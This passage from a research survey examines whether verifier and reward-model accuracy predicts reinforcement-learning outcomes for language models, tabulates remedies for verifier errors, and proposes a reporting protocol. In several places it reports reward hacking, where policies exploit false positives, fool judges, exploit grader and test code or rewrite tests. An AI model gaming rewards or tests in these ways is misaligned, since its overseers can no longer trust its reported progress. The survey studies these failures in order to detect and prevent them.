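A classifier does not optimise against its label errors, because its training labels stay fixed whatever it predicts. A policy can raise the false positive rate by producing more outputs that are wrongly rewarded. The image experiments contain nothing like the empty answers or generic openings that came to dominate some training runs.

The comparison works better for the first stage of preference learning, in which a reward model also learns from a fixed set of labels. Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case, because the key is fixed but the policy determines how often its answers match a wrong entry.

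The image results may therefore understate how misleading a synthetic test can be for exploitable errors. They are better evidence that transfer needs to be measured than of how much transfer to expect with rewards. Taori and colleagues also studied changes in the test images, not errors in the training signal, so their correlations are not direct evidence about training on faulty rewards.

### Whether a verifier's accuracy predicts training

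Measuring a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a policy, so researchers often use it to choose a reward. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (*VerifyBench*, 2025) tested how well this works. They built a benchmark of 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. They then used five verifiers to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO.

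| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |

Training with gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B as the judge clearly improved the policy, while the weaker judges could make it worse. Gupta and Joshi drew their two thresholds from this experiment, in which judges below 81% harmed the policy and judges above 92% helped it. No judge fell between the thresholds, so the results don't show where harm turns into benefit.

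The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Math-Verify is fourth on the main set but second on the harder one, partly because the harder set consists of answers on which language models disagreed. On the main set, it scored 85.6% on numerical answers but close to chance on multiple-choice and text answers, so its overall score of 67.0% is misleading for training on maths problems with numerical answers.

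The same problem affects the comparison in *xVerify* (2025), which trained language models to check answers. Its 7-billion-parameter verifier was 97.5% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, yet Gupta and Joshi report that it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. On maths questions alone, the accuracies were 96.4% and 86.7%. If the policy trained mostly on maths, the relevant advantage was about 10 points rather than 32. That makes the small gain less surprising, but the result still shows that a clearly more accurate verifier can bring little benefit in training.

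Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgments, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on a combined measure of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

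*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well, but was necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. This difference is plausible because best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so its outputs stay closer to ordinary answers than those of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* recommends adopting the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model within one's own setup instead of just downloading the top-ranked model.

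A reward model's accuracy depends on which answers are used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs, drawn from a given distribution, that the reward model and the true reward rank in the same order. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs from other models may be misleading.

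Even when verifiers are ranked on suitable answers, the ranking may not match how well they train policies. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, yet trained better policies. Static accuracy is useful for ruling out very poor verifiers but is a weak basis for choosing among good ones.

### Which errors each remedy has faced

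Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and listed the errors researchers had used to test each type of remedy. The table summarizes their findings.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Main gap or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | Random errors, format-based false negatives, real reward models | Failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes |
| Noise-robust regularisation | Random label errors | Depends on the base model |
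| Stronger verifiers | Natural false negatives, judge hacking | Studies rarely report the new verifier's false positives |
| Hardening a judge | Text known to fool judges | One policy and judge, or no policy training |
| Structural checks | Shortcuts in logic tasks, hacking of process reward models | Specific to the task |
| Auditing data | Wrong labels, leaky tests, hacks in training examples | Covers only the audited data |
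| Hardening the environment | Exploits of graders and test code | Mostly without training |
| Using an oracle on some steps | Planted plateaus and collapses | Needs the oracle on 10% to 50% of steps |
| Detecting or suppressing hacking | Onset of hacking, rewritten tests | Detection alone does not prevent it; suppression faced one exploit |
| Combining judges | Correlated judges, text known to fool them | No policy training |

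No remedy in the survey has worked against all three of random, systematic and exploitable errors. Most rows also come from different policies, tasks and baselines, so comparing them would mix the effect of the remedy with the effect of the setup. The literature therefore lacks the scores needed to calculate a rank correlation between these testbeds.

### What to report, and why

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make future results easier to compare. Under it, researchers report both error rates, with their uncertainty, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If an oracle finds that a verifier accepted 10 of 200 wrong outputs, the false positive rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. The second measurement is necessary because these rates can change. In one study they cite, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among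 the criteria it newly credited, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

The protocol also includes reporting an oracle's score beside the training reward, because the reward can rise while quality falls. In one run that used the policy's own majority answer as the label, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Authors should also name the oracle, since Gupta and Joshi found that the same method scored differently in papers that used different graders.

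The protocol also includes control runs with random and format-only rewards, and results from several model families. With only one family, a reader cannot tell whether a remedy worked or the model would have resisted the error without it.

Benchmarks should postdate the model's training data to avoid contamination, which Gupta and Joshi warn threatens every result from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Contamination could also distort a transfer test. If almost any training helps the model recall answers, many methods will appear to work on every testbed, and the testbeds will seem to agree more than they should.

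The protocol also includes results by problem and category, because averages can hide damage even on a clean benchmark. In one study of self-generated rewards, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average single-attempt score stayed flat or rose.

Authors should also describe the structure of the errors and test false positives separately from false negatives. But the protocol does not require them to run each method on random, planted and natural errors, so they could follow it fully without showing whether success on one testbed predicts success on another.
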